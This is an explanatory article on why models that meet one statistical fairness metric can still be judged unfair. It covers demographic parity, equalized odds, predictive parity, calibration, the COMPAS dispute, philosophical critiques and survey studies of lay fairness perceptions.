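# Why technically fair models can be perceived as unfair

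## What it means for a model to be fair by a metric, and to be seen as fair

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer models treat people justly when they help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Much of the work comes from computer science, where researchers test a model with a fairness metric, a number that compares how the model treats different groups. The model counts as fair if the groups are treated equally or the gap between them is small. A model is technically fair when it meets a stated criterion of this kind on stated data, though it may not meet others. Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a decision or system to be, and social scientists mostly study it by asking people. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that meet their technical requirements but are still regarded as unjust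 by the people subject to their decisions.

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to screen loan applications from two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan and 40 would default. In group B, 30 would repay and 70 would default. The model approves 48 repayers and 4 defaulters in group A, and 24 repayers and 7 defaulters in group B. An applicant from group B who hears that the bank approved 52 people from A and only 31 from B may well call the model biased. The bank can correctly answer that, in either group, someone who would repay has an 80% chance of approval and someone who would default has a 10% chance.

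### What the metrics compare

A true positive is an applicant the model approves who would repay, and a false positive is one it approves who would default. False negatives are the applicants it rejects who would repay, 12 in group A and 6 in group B. True negatives are those it rejects who would default.

"Positive" refers to the outcome that the model predicts, which need not be good for the person. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studied scores that courts use to predict reoffending. There, a false positive is a defendant who is rated high-risk but would not have reoffended, so the mistake harms the defendant. In the loan case, a false positive mainly costs the bank money, and the mistake that an applicant resents is the false negative.

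A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome the model is meant to predict. It is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The other relevant quantities can be calculated from the same counts.

| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Metric that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 52 of 100 (52%) | 31 of 100 (31%) | Demographic parity |
| Repayers approved | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | Equal opportunity; equalized odds |
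| Defaulters approved | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | Equalized odds |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 48 of 52 (92%) | 24 of 31 (77%) | Predictive parity; calibration |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 12 of 48 (25%) | 6 of 69 (9%) | Calibration |

In the formulas, G is the applicant's group, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, Y = 0 means that the applicant would default, and D = 1 means that the model approves the applicant. The vertical bar means "given", so the base rate of group A, written P(Y = 1 | G = A), is the probability that a member of group A would repay.

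Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, requires that each group receive the positive decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The bank's model fails this test, with approval rates of 52% and 31%. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) also consider a cruder rule, quantitative parity, which requires the same number of approvals in each group regardless of group size. The two rules are equivalent here because each group has 100 applicants, but they would differ if group B had 200.

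Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that demographic parity does not secure fairness, even though it looks like the obvious meaning of equal treatment. A bank could satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose it approved 31 repayers from group A and 31 people at random from group B. The approval rates would match, but only about 9 of the 31 borrowers from group B would be able to repay, and some 21 of the group's 30 repayers would go without a loan. Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect model, which would approve 60 people from A and 30 from B.

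Hardt and his co-authors therefore proposed comparing people who have the same true outcome. Equal opportunity requires that, among those who truly qualify, each group is selected at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for those who do not qualify:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The bank's model meets both conditions of equalized odds, since it approves 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in each group. The overall approval rates still differ because the groups contain different shares of repayers and defaulters. Group A's approval rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52, and group B's is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31. The entire gap that offends the applicant from group B therefore comes from the difference in base rates, which equalized odds does not explain.

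Predictive parity turns the comparison round and starts from the decision. Among those selected, the same share in each group must truly qualify:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The bank's model fails this test too, but this time the disparity could be seen as unfair to group A. Among approved borrowers, 8% default in group A and 23% in group B, so a refused applicant from group A could complain that the model is too lenient with group B. Changing the cutoffs would not have resolved both complaints, because when base rates differ, a model that approves some repayers and some defaulters cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

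Many models produce a score before anyone makes a yes-or-no decision, and calibration within groups is a test of the score S. A given score must correspond to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group, for every value s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

If the score has only two values, "approve" and "refuse", then calibration implies predictive parity, as Chouldechova points out. With more than two values, calibration no longer guarantees predictive parity. Suppose a bank approves everyone who scores 0.9 or 0.6, and the score is calibrated, so that in both groups 90% of applicants with a 0.9 repay and 60% of those with a 0.6 do. If group A's approved applicants are 40 people at 0.9 and 10 at 0.6, while group B's are 10 at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6, then 84% of the approved applicants repay in A and 66% in B.

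All of these metrics are what Hardt and colleagues call oblivious, meaning that they depend only on how group, outcome and prediction are related, and ignore which features the model uses and how it reached its answer. Suppose the bank's model relied on repayment history, and a rival's model produced the same table from applicants' shopping habits. Every metric would be identical for the two models. Hardt and colleagues proved that their own proposal has this limit, since two situations that intuitively call for different verdicts can produce data that no oblivious test can tell apart. They accepted the limit partly because outsiders often cannot inspect a commercial score or its training data, and partly because looking further would mean making contestable judgements about particular features. Applicants make such judgements all the time, so the limit matters a good deal for perception.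 Hiding group membership from the model, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, does not help much either, because other features often reveal it.

Individual fairness drops the comparison of groups and asks that similar people be treated similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, write it as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d(x, y) is the distance between two applicants for the purpose at hand, M(x) and M(y) are the chances of each result that the model assigns to them, and D (no longer the decision) is the gap between those chances. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 65% and 75%. The difficulty is the distance. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they counted its justification among the most challenging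 parts of their scheme. People who disagree about what makes two borrowers alike will disagree about whether the model passes.

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reports that Verma and Rubin reviewed more than 20 formal definitions of fairness, including causal ones that concern the effect of group membership itself on the decision.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

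Someone who calls a model fair may mean that it satisfies a metric, that people judge it fair, that people accept its use, or that its use is justified. Writers easily confuse these claims. Lindermayr and colleagues, for instance, state that a system which people perceive as unjust "will not be trusted, accepted, or considered legitimate", but they are more careful when they set out their framework, where they deny that perceived fairness alone determines acceptance. The more careful position is better because each of the four claims can be true while the next is false.

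COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending, satisfied a fairness metric without convincing its critics. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that it was biased against black defendants because, among people who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that it met predictive parity. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants and confirmed this for all but the lowest cutoffs. She also found the scores approximately calibrated. She nevertheless insists that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. On that view, meeting predictive parity could not settle whether COMPAS was fair.

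People could judge a system fair and still reject it. Suppose a bank lends by lottery. Every applicant has the same chance, so the lottery satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, and many people would concede that it is fair. Few of them would want their savings lent out that way. Evidence from actual systems is scarce because few researchers have studied the effects of judging a system fair. Their findings are mixed, and the ones described here concern trust, which is only a rough proxy for acceptance. Starke and colleagues report that Kasinidou and colleagues found no correlation between perceived fairness and trust in an algorithm, whereas Shin and co-authors found that perceived fairness raised trust in a recommendation.

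A study that asked about fairness separately from trust and support gives better evidence that these judgements can differ. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) showed 1,193 US residents a description of an algorithm that assists with hiring or bail decisions, then asked how fair and objective it was, how much they trusted it and whether they supported it. One version of the hiring algorithm gave priority to members of historically marginalised groups. Participants rated this version less fair than a baseline algorithm whose treatment of groups was not described, but the researchers found no significant drop in trust or support. More liberal participants also trusted and supported it more, without a matching trend in their fairness ratings. The lack of a significant drop is only weak evidence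 that trust and support did not fall, but fairness ratings alone would still have given a misleading picture of who was willing to see the algorithm used.

People may also accept a use that nothing justifies. Starke and colleagues describe a study by Wang (2018) in which respondents were more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes when they attributed them to an algorithm rather than a person. Discrimination is just as wrong when it is attributed to an algorithm, so the greater acceptance is not evidence that the use is justified. People may tolerate a system only because they have no alternative, which is not enough to make it socially acceptable. A system's use for a given purpose is socially acceptable if the society that lives with it judges that use to be justified. Whether that judgment is right is a moral and political question, which survey data can inform but not settle.

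### How researchers measure perceived fairness

Psychologists who study fairness in organisations distinguish four dimensions of it, and research on algorithms has taken them over. In the loan case they come to this:

- Distributive fairness is about the outcome: who gets the loans.
- Procedural fairness is about how the bank reaches the decision.
- Interpersonal fairness is about whether the bank treats applicants with respect.
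- Informational fairness is about whether it explains the decision adequately.

The group metrics all deal with outcomes, so they cover at most the distributive dimension. An applicant who says "unfair" may have any of the four dimensions in mind, and a researcher's findings depend on how the question is asked.

Researchers usually measure perceived fairness with rating scales. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, seven used a single question, such as "how fair was this decision?", with five or seven possible answers, and 16 adapted existing fairness scales. They found no validated multidimensional scale for algorithmic decisions. The journal version, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022), expanded the review to 58 studies.

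A single question cannot show which dimension a person had in mind, and a longer scale can mix fairness with other judgments. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants rated their agreement with six statements about a decision process on a seven-point scale. Four of the statements concern fairness, for instance that the process is fair to job-seekers. The other two concern quality, namely that the process will lead to great hiring decisions and that it will make mistakes. Answers to the six statements were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.91). This can mean that the statements capture one thing, but that thing could be general approval rather than fairness.

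A field experiment at a German university gives some reason to suspect that fairness ratings reflect general approval, or something like it. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) studied 329 students in 39 courses as they received topics for presentations and projects. Lecturers told some courses that they would assign the topics themselves and others that an AI would do it, and in some courses they added that the process was fair. The same matching algorithm actually assigned the topics in every course. Average fairness ratings in the four conditions were between 3.66 and 3.79 out of 5, and the analysis favoured the view that neither the supposed decision-maker nor the assurance of fairness made any difference. Students who found their own topic more favourable gave higher ratings on all four dimensions of fairness, including the procedural one, although the procedure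 was identical for everyone. The students reported the favourability themselves in the same survey, and the researchers did not assign good and bad topics at random, so contented students may simply have given high marks throughout. If they did, the scale would still be a poor measure of how fair they found the procedure.

Ratings also depend heavily on what people read beforehand. In experiments by Lima and colleagues, participants were told that the "fair" version of the algorithm treated everyone equally and was equally likely to recommend people regardless of their group. Participants of every political leaning liked it. The researchers chose plain wording so that participants would not have to work out unequal effects for themselves, and they note that other notions of fairness might have won less support. Participants endorsed a stated principle without seeing a table of outcomes, such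 as 52 approvals for one group and 31 for the other.

Forced choices can show which metric people prefer even when they approve of all of them in ratings. Sasaki and colleagues used both methods on the same people, with 1,000 respondents each in China, France, Japan and the United States. For three scenarios (hiring, a school art prize and an employee award), respondents first rated their agreement with four metrics and then picked the one they would adopt. They rated most of the metrics as acceptable, but their choices showed clearer preferences. French respondents, for example, rated all four about equally but picked quantitative parity most often.

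A person's choice doesn't show how strongly they hold it or why they made it, though. The researchers say the French result could mean that respondents thought the rule was best, found it easiest to understand, or picked at random. To limit random answers, they kept only the 1,533 of the 4,000 respondents who had answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly. In the English questionnaire printed with the study, the explanation of demographic parity, which is labelled "Equal Ratio", repeats the text for quantitative parity almost word for word, although the worked example below it is correct. If respondents saw that text, some of them were choosing between two rules with nearly identical descriptions.

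The options in a survey also affect which metrics people appear to support. Sasaki and colleagues let respondents adopt a different rule, and in Japan many did so for the art prize, where the groups were children of artists and children of other parents. The researchers infer that these respondents thought a pupil's parents should play no part in the award. Without the option of a different rule, they would have been counted as supporting some metric.

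Interviews and workshops can bring out objections that nobody thought to list. Some of the people whom Binns and colleagues questioned, in a study that Starke and colleagues review, thought it unfair for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data at all. On a seven-point scale, they would give the same 1 as someone who only wanted a different cutoff. But interview studies are usually too small to show much about how common an objection is. In *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023) examined 283 studies from two leading computing conferences. The interview studies had a median of 16 participants, compared with 160 for studies that people completed remotely.

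Interviewers also influence answers. Van Berkel and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell and colleagues in which participants evaluated a piece of technology. Their evaluations rose by a factor of 2.5 when they believed the interviewer had developed it, and by a factor of five when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. The experiment did not study fairness, but a developer who asks applicants in person whether the loan model is fair should expect some answers to be more favorable out of politeness.

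Across methods, most participants in these studies live in the United States, and the median study lasts a single day. A study that short records a first reaction, often to a situation in which the participant has nothing at stake. Very few of these studies could show how people judge a model after living with its decisions for a year.

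## Why a model that passes one fairness test fails another

The bank's loan model met equalized odds but failed predictive parity. It could not have met both, for an algebraic reason that also underlies the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness.

### How base rates tie the metrics together

Take a group of N applicants in which a share p would repay. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers whom the model approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters whom it approves. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who would repay. The group contains pN repayers and (1 − p)N defaulters, so the model approves TPR × pN repayers and FPR × (1 − p)N defaulters. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is (1 − PPV)/PPV. The group size N cancels, which leaves

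[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and, after rearranging, the identity on which Chouldechova built her argument:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group A the right-hand side is 60/40 × 4/48 × 0.8 = 0.1, and for group B it is 30/70 × 7/24 × 0.8 = 0.1. In both groups, this matches the 10% of defaulters that the bank approves. The derivation uses only counts of people, so it also holds for a loan officer who decides by instinct.

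The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the odds that a member of the group would repay. It is 1.5 in group A and about 0.43 in group B. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ by the ratio of those odds, which is 3.5. To match group A's PPV of 92% while still approving 24 of group B's 30 repayers, the bank could approve only 2 of group B's 70 defaulters, or 2.9%. The model would then satisfy predictive parity and equal opportunity, but not equalized odds. If the bank instead approved 10% of defaulters in each group, it could not achieve predictive parity at 92%, because the 7 approved defaulters from group B would require 84 approved repayers, and group B has only 30.

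The conflict has three exceptions, assuming that each group contains both repayers and defaulters. When base rates are equal, the first factor is the same for both groups and the conflict disappears, though a model can still fail any of the tests. The conflict also disappears if the model never approves a defaulter. Everyone it approves then repays, so PPV is 100% in both groups and the bank can approve the same share of repayers in each. The model can still turn repayers away, so this exception is broader than perfect prediction, which is how writers often describe it. The third exception is a model that approves no repayers, which is useless in practice. Its PPV is zero in both groups, or undefined if it approves nobody.

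Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The theorem combines a strict form of calibration with two conditions that extend equalized odds to scores. Calibration here requires that, within each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7, for example, have the outcome. The other two conditions require the average score to be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome (balance for the positive class) and among people who do not (balance for the negative class).

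The loan example shows why the three conditions conflict. Suppose repayers have the same average score, x, in both groups, and defaulters have the same average score, y. If the scores are calibrated, seven of every ten people with a score of 0.7 repay, so the scores in each group add up to its number of repayers. That gives 60x + 40y = 60 for group A and 30x + 70y = 30 for group B. The first equation simplifies to y = 1.5(1 − x), and the second to y ≈ 0.43(1 − x). Both can be true only if x = 1 and y = 0, so every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter must score 0.

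Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only exceptions to the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

Adding demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, restricts the model further. A group's approval rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different repayment rates (p), their approval rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, which means defaulters are as likely to get a loan as repayers. The lending lottery meets that condition, and so does any other rule that ignores whether people will repay. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reports a similar result for training data. When base rates differ, removing group information both overall and within each outcome class removes all predictive signal. The paper's main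 contribution is extending the impossibility results from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist.

Suppose the bank gives up equalized odds and adopts demographic parity, keeping its 52 approvals in group A and raising group B's from 31 to 52. Group B has only 30 repayers, so at least 22 of its 52 borrowers, or 42%, would default. The number would probably be higher, because the model cannot identify which 6 of the 69 people it refused would have repaid. If the bank chose the 21 extra borrowers from those 69 at random, about 2 of them would repay, and about half of group B's borrowers would default. Cutting group A's approvals to 31 would also make the approval rates equal, but then at least 29 of group A's 60 repayers would be refused a loan. Whether demographic parity justifies these extra defaults or refusals depends on what the model is used for. Chouldechova considers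 it well suited to employment and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica and Northpointe analyzed the same defendants when they argued about COMPAS in 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes obtaining two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matching them to later arrests. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated 5 and above as "higher risk" and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

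| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

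ProPublica based its charge of bias on the second and third rows, while Northpointe based its defence on the last, where the two groups' figures are close. In a passage ProPublica quoted in its reply, Northpointe called the disparity in errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

Both calculations were right, and the identity connects them. It gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. Because the base rates differed, a tool with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates of some kind. But the base rates alone did not determine the size of the gap. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and TPR for black defendants as for white ones, its false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 38% rather than 45%. The actual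 gap was wider mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. The disparity remained when ProPublica used a stricter cutoff, counting only scores of 8 and above as high risk. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk.

The two calculations are easy to confuse. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of black defendants rated higher risk had been misclassified, compared with 23% of white defendants with similar scores. Those figures are actually the percentages of non-reoffending defendants who were rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of black and 41% of white defendants were not arrested again, so the comparison ProPublica described would favour black defendants.

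The two sides were answering different people's questions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be labelled dangerous anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

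Unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal penalties. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives defendants rated low-risk a minimum penalty and those rated high-risk a maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties for black and white defendants differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With ProPublica's figures and a one-year difference between the penalties, black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants.

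*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data set inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the predictive values, on which Northpointe relied, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Whether fairness requires any of these metrics

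The theorems are worrying if fairness requires all the conditions they show to be incompatible. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that, outside the special cases, any set of risk scores can naturally be criticized as biased. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) were less troubled because they thought the theorems mostly reveal conflicts between criteria that are themselves problematic.

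Brian Hedden (2021) defended a similar view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin at random and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The coins have different biases, and each has a label stating its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, Hedden's predictor uses the number on the label as the person's risk score. It predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below 0.5.

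His argument has two premises. The first is that this predictor is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms. It does not use the rooms to make predictions, the label is clearly the relevant evidence and not a stand-in for the room, and no other predictor could be expected to do better. The second is that a perfectly fair predictor meets every condition that fairness requires. So if this predictor can violate a metric, fairness does not require satisfying that metric.

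Hedden then arranges the coins in a way that produces violations. In the first room, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In the second, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. He supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, so half the people in each room get heads.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
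| Coin lands heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, among those who get tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predicted tails, among those who get heads | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Get heads, among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Average score of those who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

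The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and both balance conditions. The two rooms have equal base rates, so a difference in base rates can't be the cause. The violations occur because the second room, unlike the first, is full of close calls, with labels near 0.5. Any predictor, however even-handed, makes more mistakes about close calls.

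Calibration within groups is the only criterion the predictor cannot violate, because a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room. Hedden thinks fairness may well require calibration, since a score that meant different things in different groups would in effect treat people differently because of their group. He does not think calibration is enough, and the loan example supports him. A bank could give everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the bank would be judging each applicant only by group membership.

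One counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary for fairness, even if the example is artificial. Hedden grants that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not shape the people in them. He also grants that real groups with equal base rates probably do not differ as sharply as the rooms do in their mix of clear cases and close calls. He gives another version without coins, in which real people are assigned at random to two rooms. A calibrated model predicts whether they will default, based on features they may have acquired through injustice. Its predictions may again violate the ten criteria, but they hardly treat anyone unfairly for being in a particular room.

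In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) object that Hedden chose the wrong kind of prediction. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas most predictions about people rest on data from other, similar people. They argue that this difference matters morally, so a metric that is unnecessary in Hedden's case may still be necessary when a bank judges an applicant by the records of others. The objection weakens the step from coins to credit scores, because even in his second version Hedden assumes that each person's score is that person's true probability, which a bank cannot check for a single applicant. But a morally important difference does not by itself show that fairness requires any particular group metric.

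Other philosophers question the special status of calibration. Benjamin Eva argues that a form of calibration is not sufficient for fairness and that base rate tracking is necessary. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates, which is 0.3 in the loan example. *Reevaluating COMPAS* applies his argument to COMPAS. Base rate tracking is a weaker demand than calibration, but *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is also incompatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. In the loan example, if repayers average x and defaulters average y in both groups, the groups' average scores differ by 0.3 × (x − y), which equals 0.3 only if the scores are perfect.

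*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that fairness does not require calibration. It reasons that nobody thinks people who make hiring decisions are unfairly biased just because their judgments are uncalibrated, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be held to a different standard. If that is right, developers may adjust a model's outputs to reduce a gap in false positive rates, even if this makes the model less calibrated.

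Hedden's conclusion is also limited to predictions and does not cover what people do with them. A fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision, and he thinks it will sometimes be better to change the decision rule or the surrounding society than the prediction. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, object to separating predictions from decisions so sharply. They argue that predictive models must themselves meet standards of justice as well as accuracy, and that engineers are responsible for meeting those standards of justice. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the whole debate about making algorithms fair is misdirected, because algorithms' statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people in the institutions that use them.

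### The case for comparing error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman defends a version of ProPublica's measure. She argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were describing different things. With predictive parity, a judge can tell how far to believe a score without knowing the defendant's race. In her view, fairness mostly concerns how people are treated, which depends on how harmful mistakes would be as well as on belief.

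She illustrates the difference with a doctor who recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies, but an untreated case would be fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial and find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but criminal law treats a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal.

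Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, and calls equality of this ratio error ratio parity. In ProPublica's data the ratio is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as though the tool treats a missed reoffender as the more serious mistake when the defendant is black, and a false alarm when the defendant is white. People would recognise discrimination if a court openly required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants and only a balance of probabilities for black defendants.

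Hellman concedes that unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives can mislead. COMPAS could apply the same cutoff to everyone and still produce different ratios, because the ratio also depends on how many people in each group are near the cutoff and how many are far above or below it. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in the first room and 1 in the second, although the predictor treats everyone alike. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a sign that something may be unfair, not as unfairness in itself. Hedden allows that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ over how much weight that evidence deserves.

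Hellman thinks unequal error ratios matter most when the groups have a history of mistreatment, because the difference in base rates then has two likely explanations. One is that the data are wrong. COMPAS was tested against arrests, and if the police are more likely to arrest black reoffenders than white ones, the recorded base rates of 51% and 39% exaggerate the real difference in offending. Hellman cites an American case from the 1970s about a law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 and men only at 21. The state pointed to higher drunk-driving arrests among young men, and Justice Brennan replied that the police might arrest reckless young men and escort reckless young women home. This problem affects every metric in the COMPAS table, because a score calibrated to arrests may not be calibrated to crime.

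The other explanation is that the data are accurate but reflect earlier injustice. Suppose that leaving school early predicts reoffending, and that black defendants left school early more often because their schools were worse. A tool that uses schooling then rates them as higher risk because others treated them unfairly. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and thinks it gives officials a reason to hesitate before using such a prediction even when it is correct. Her preferred remedy is to make the predictions more accurate, if necessary by letting the model use race. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones, and a model that cannot distinguish the groups would give it the same weight for both.

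The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose objection Hellman discusses, would widen the comparison to include people the tool never scores. Much violent crime takes place within racial groups, so black residents may benefit when a tool correctly identifies black defendants who would reoffend. Huq would weigh that benefit against the harm to black defendants wrongly rated high-risk. Hellman replies that the morally relevant comparison is between the black and white people the tool scores. People who agree on every number in the COMPAS table could still disagree about this, because the dispute is over whose interests the comparison should include.

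None of these arguments justifies calling a model fair without naming the test it passed. When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, "technically fair" means fair by a test that somebody chose, and a person who objects on the basis of another test may understand the numbers correctly.

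## Which fairness metric ordinary people choose

When no model can meet every fairness metric, somebody has to choose among them, and an obvious idea is to ask the people the decisions affect. Several research teams have asked people without specialist training in machine learning or fairness research, with conflicting results. Most participants in one early experiment followed demographic parity, while participants in other studies leaned towards equal error rates. Some people preferred rules about individuals, or rules they had made up themselves.

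### Inferring a metric from repeated choices

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred which fairness metric people favoured from their choices between algorithms, rather than asking them to name one. They recruited 100 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge predictions of reoffending, and another 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer. Each screen showed ten hypothetical people, colour-coded by race and gender, along with their actual outcomes and two algorithms' predictions. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory, and why. The two algorithms always had the same overall accuracy, so nobody could prefer one for making fewer mistakes.

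Suppose a simplified screen shows five men and five women, of whom three men and one woman went on to reoffend. Algorithm 1 flags two of the men who reoffended and two women, one of whom reoffended. Algorithm 2 flags the same two women but four men, including all three who reoffended. A participant who follows demographic parity will call Algorithm 2 more discriminatory, because it flags 80% of the men and 40% of the women, while Algorithm 1 flags 40% of each. A participant who compares false negative rates will choose Algorithm 1, because it misses one of the three male reoffenders but not the female reoffender, while Algorithm 2 misses no reoffenders. A participant who compares accuracy will see no difference, because each algorithm is right about four of the men and four of the women.

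The researchers tested four candidate metrics: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates. The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong, so equalising it amounts to predictive parity. An adaptive program called EC² first gave each metric a probability of 25%. After every answer, it multiplied each metric's probability by the chance that a follower of that metric would give that answer, then rescaled the four results to total 100%. These chances reflected the assumption that people usually pick the algorithm that is more unequal by their own metric, but sometimes make mistakes.

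Suppose, for example, that people who follow demographic parity would pick Algorithm 2 in 80% of cases, those who follow equal accuracy in 50%, and those who follow either of the other two metrics in 20%. If a participant picks Algorithm 2, the probability that they follow demographic parity rises from 25% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 47%. Four such answers in a row would raise it to 86%.

The program also chose each next screen by searching 9,262 possible screens for the one that would, on average, leave the probabilities most concentrated on a single metric. Each participant saw at most 20 screens. In simulations, about 20 screens chosen this way were enough to identify the metric, whereas a random sequence took at least 600.

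Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matching a fairness metric when that metric's probability passed 80%. Demographic parity matched 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the skin cancer scenario. No other metric matched more than 4% in either scenario, and 14% and 24% of participants, respectively, matched no metric. The team had preregistered different predictions, expecting participants to choose equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine. Participants' written explanations fit the demographic parity result. A typical participant who matched that metric complained that an algorithm expected only black women to reoffend, without mentioning who actually had reoffended.

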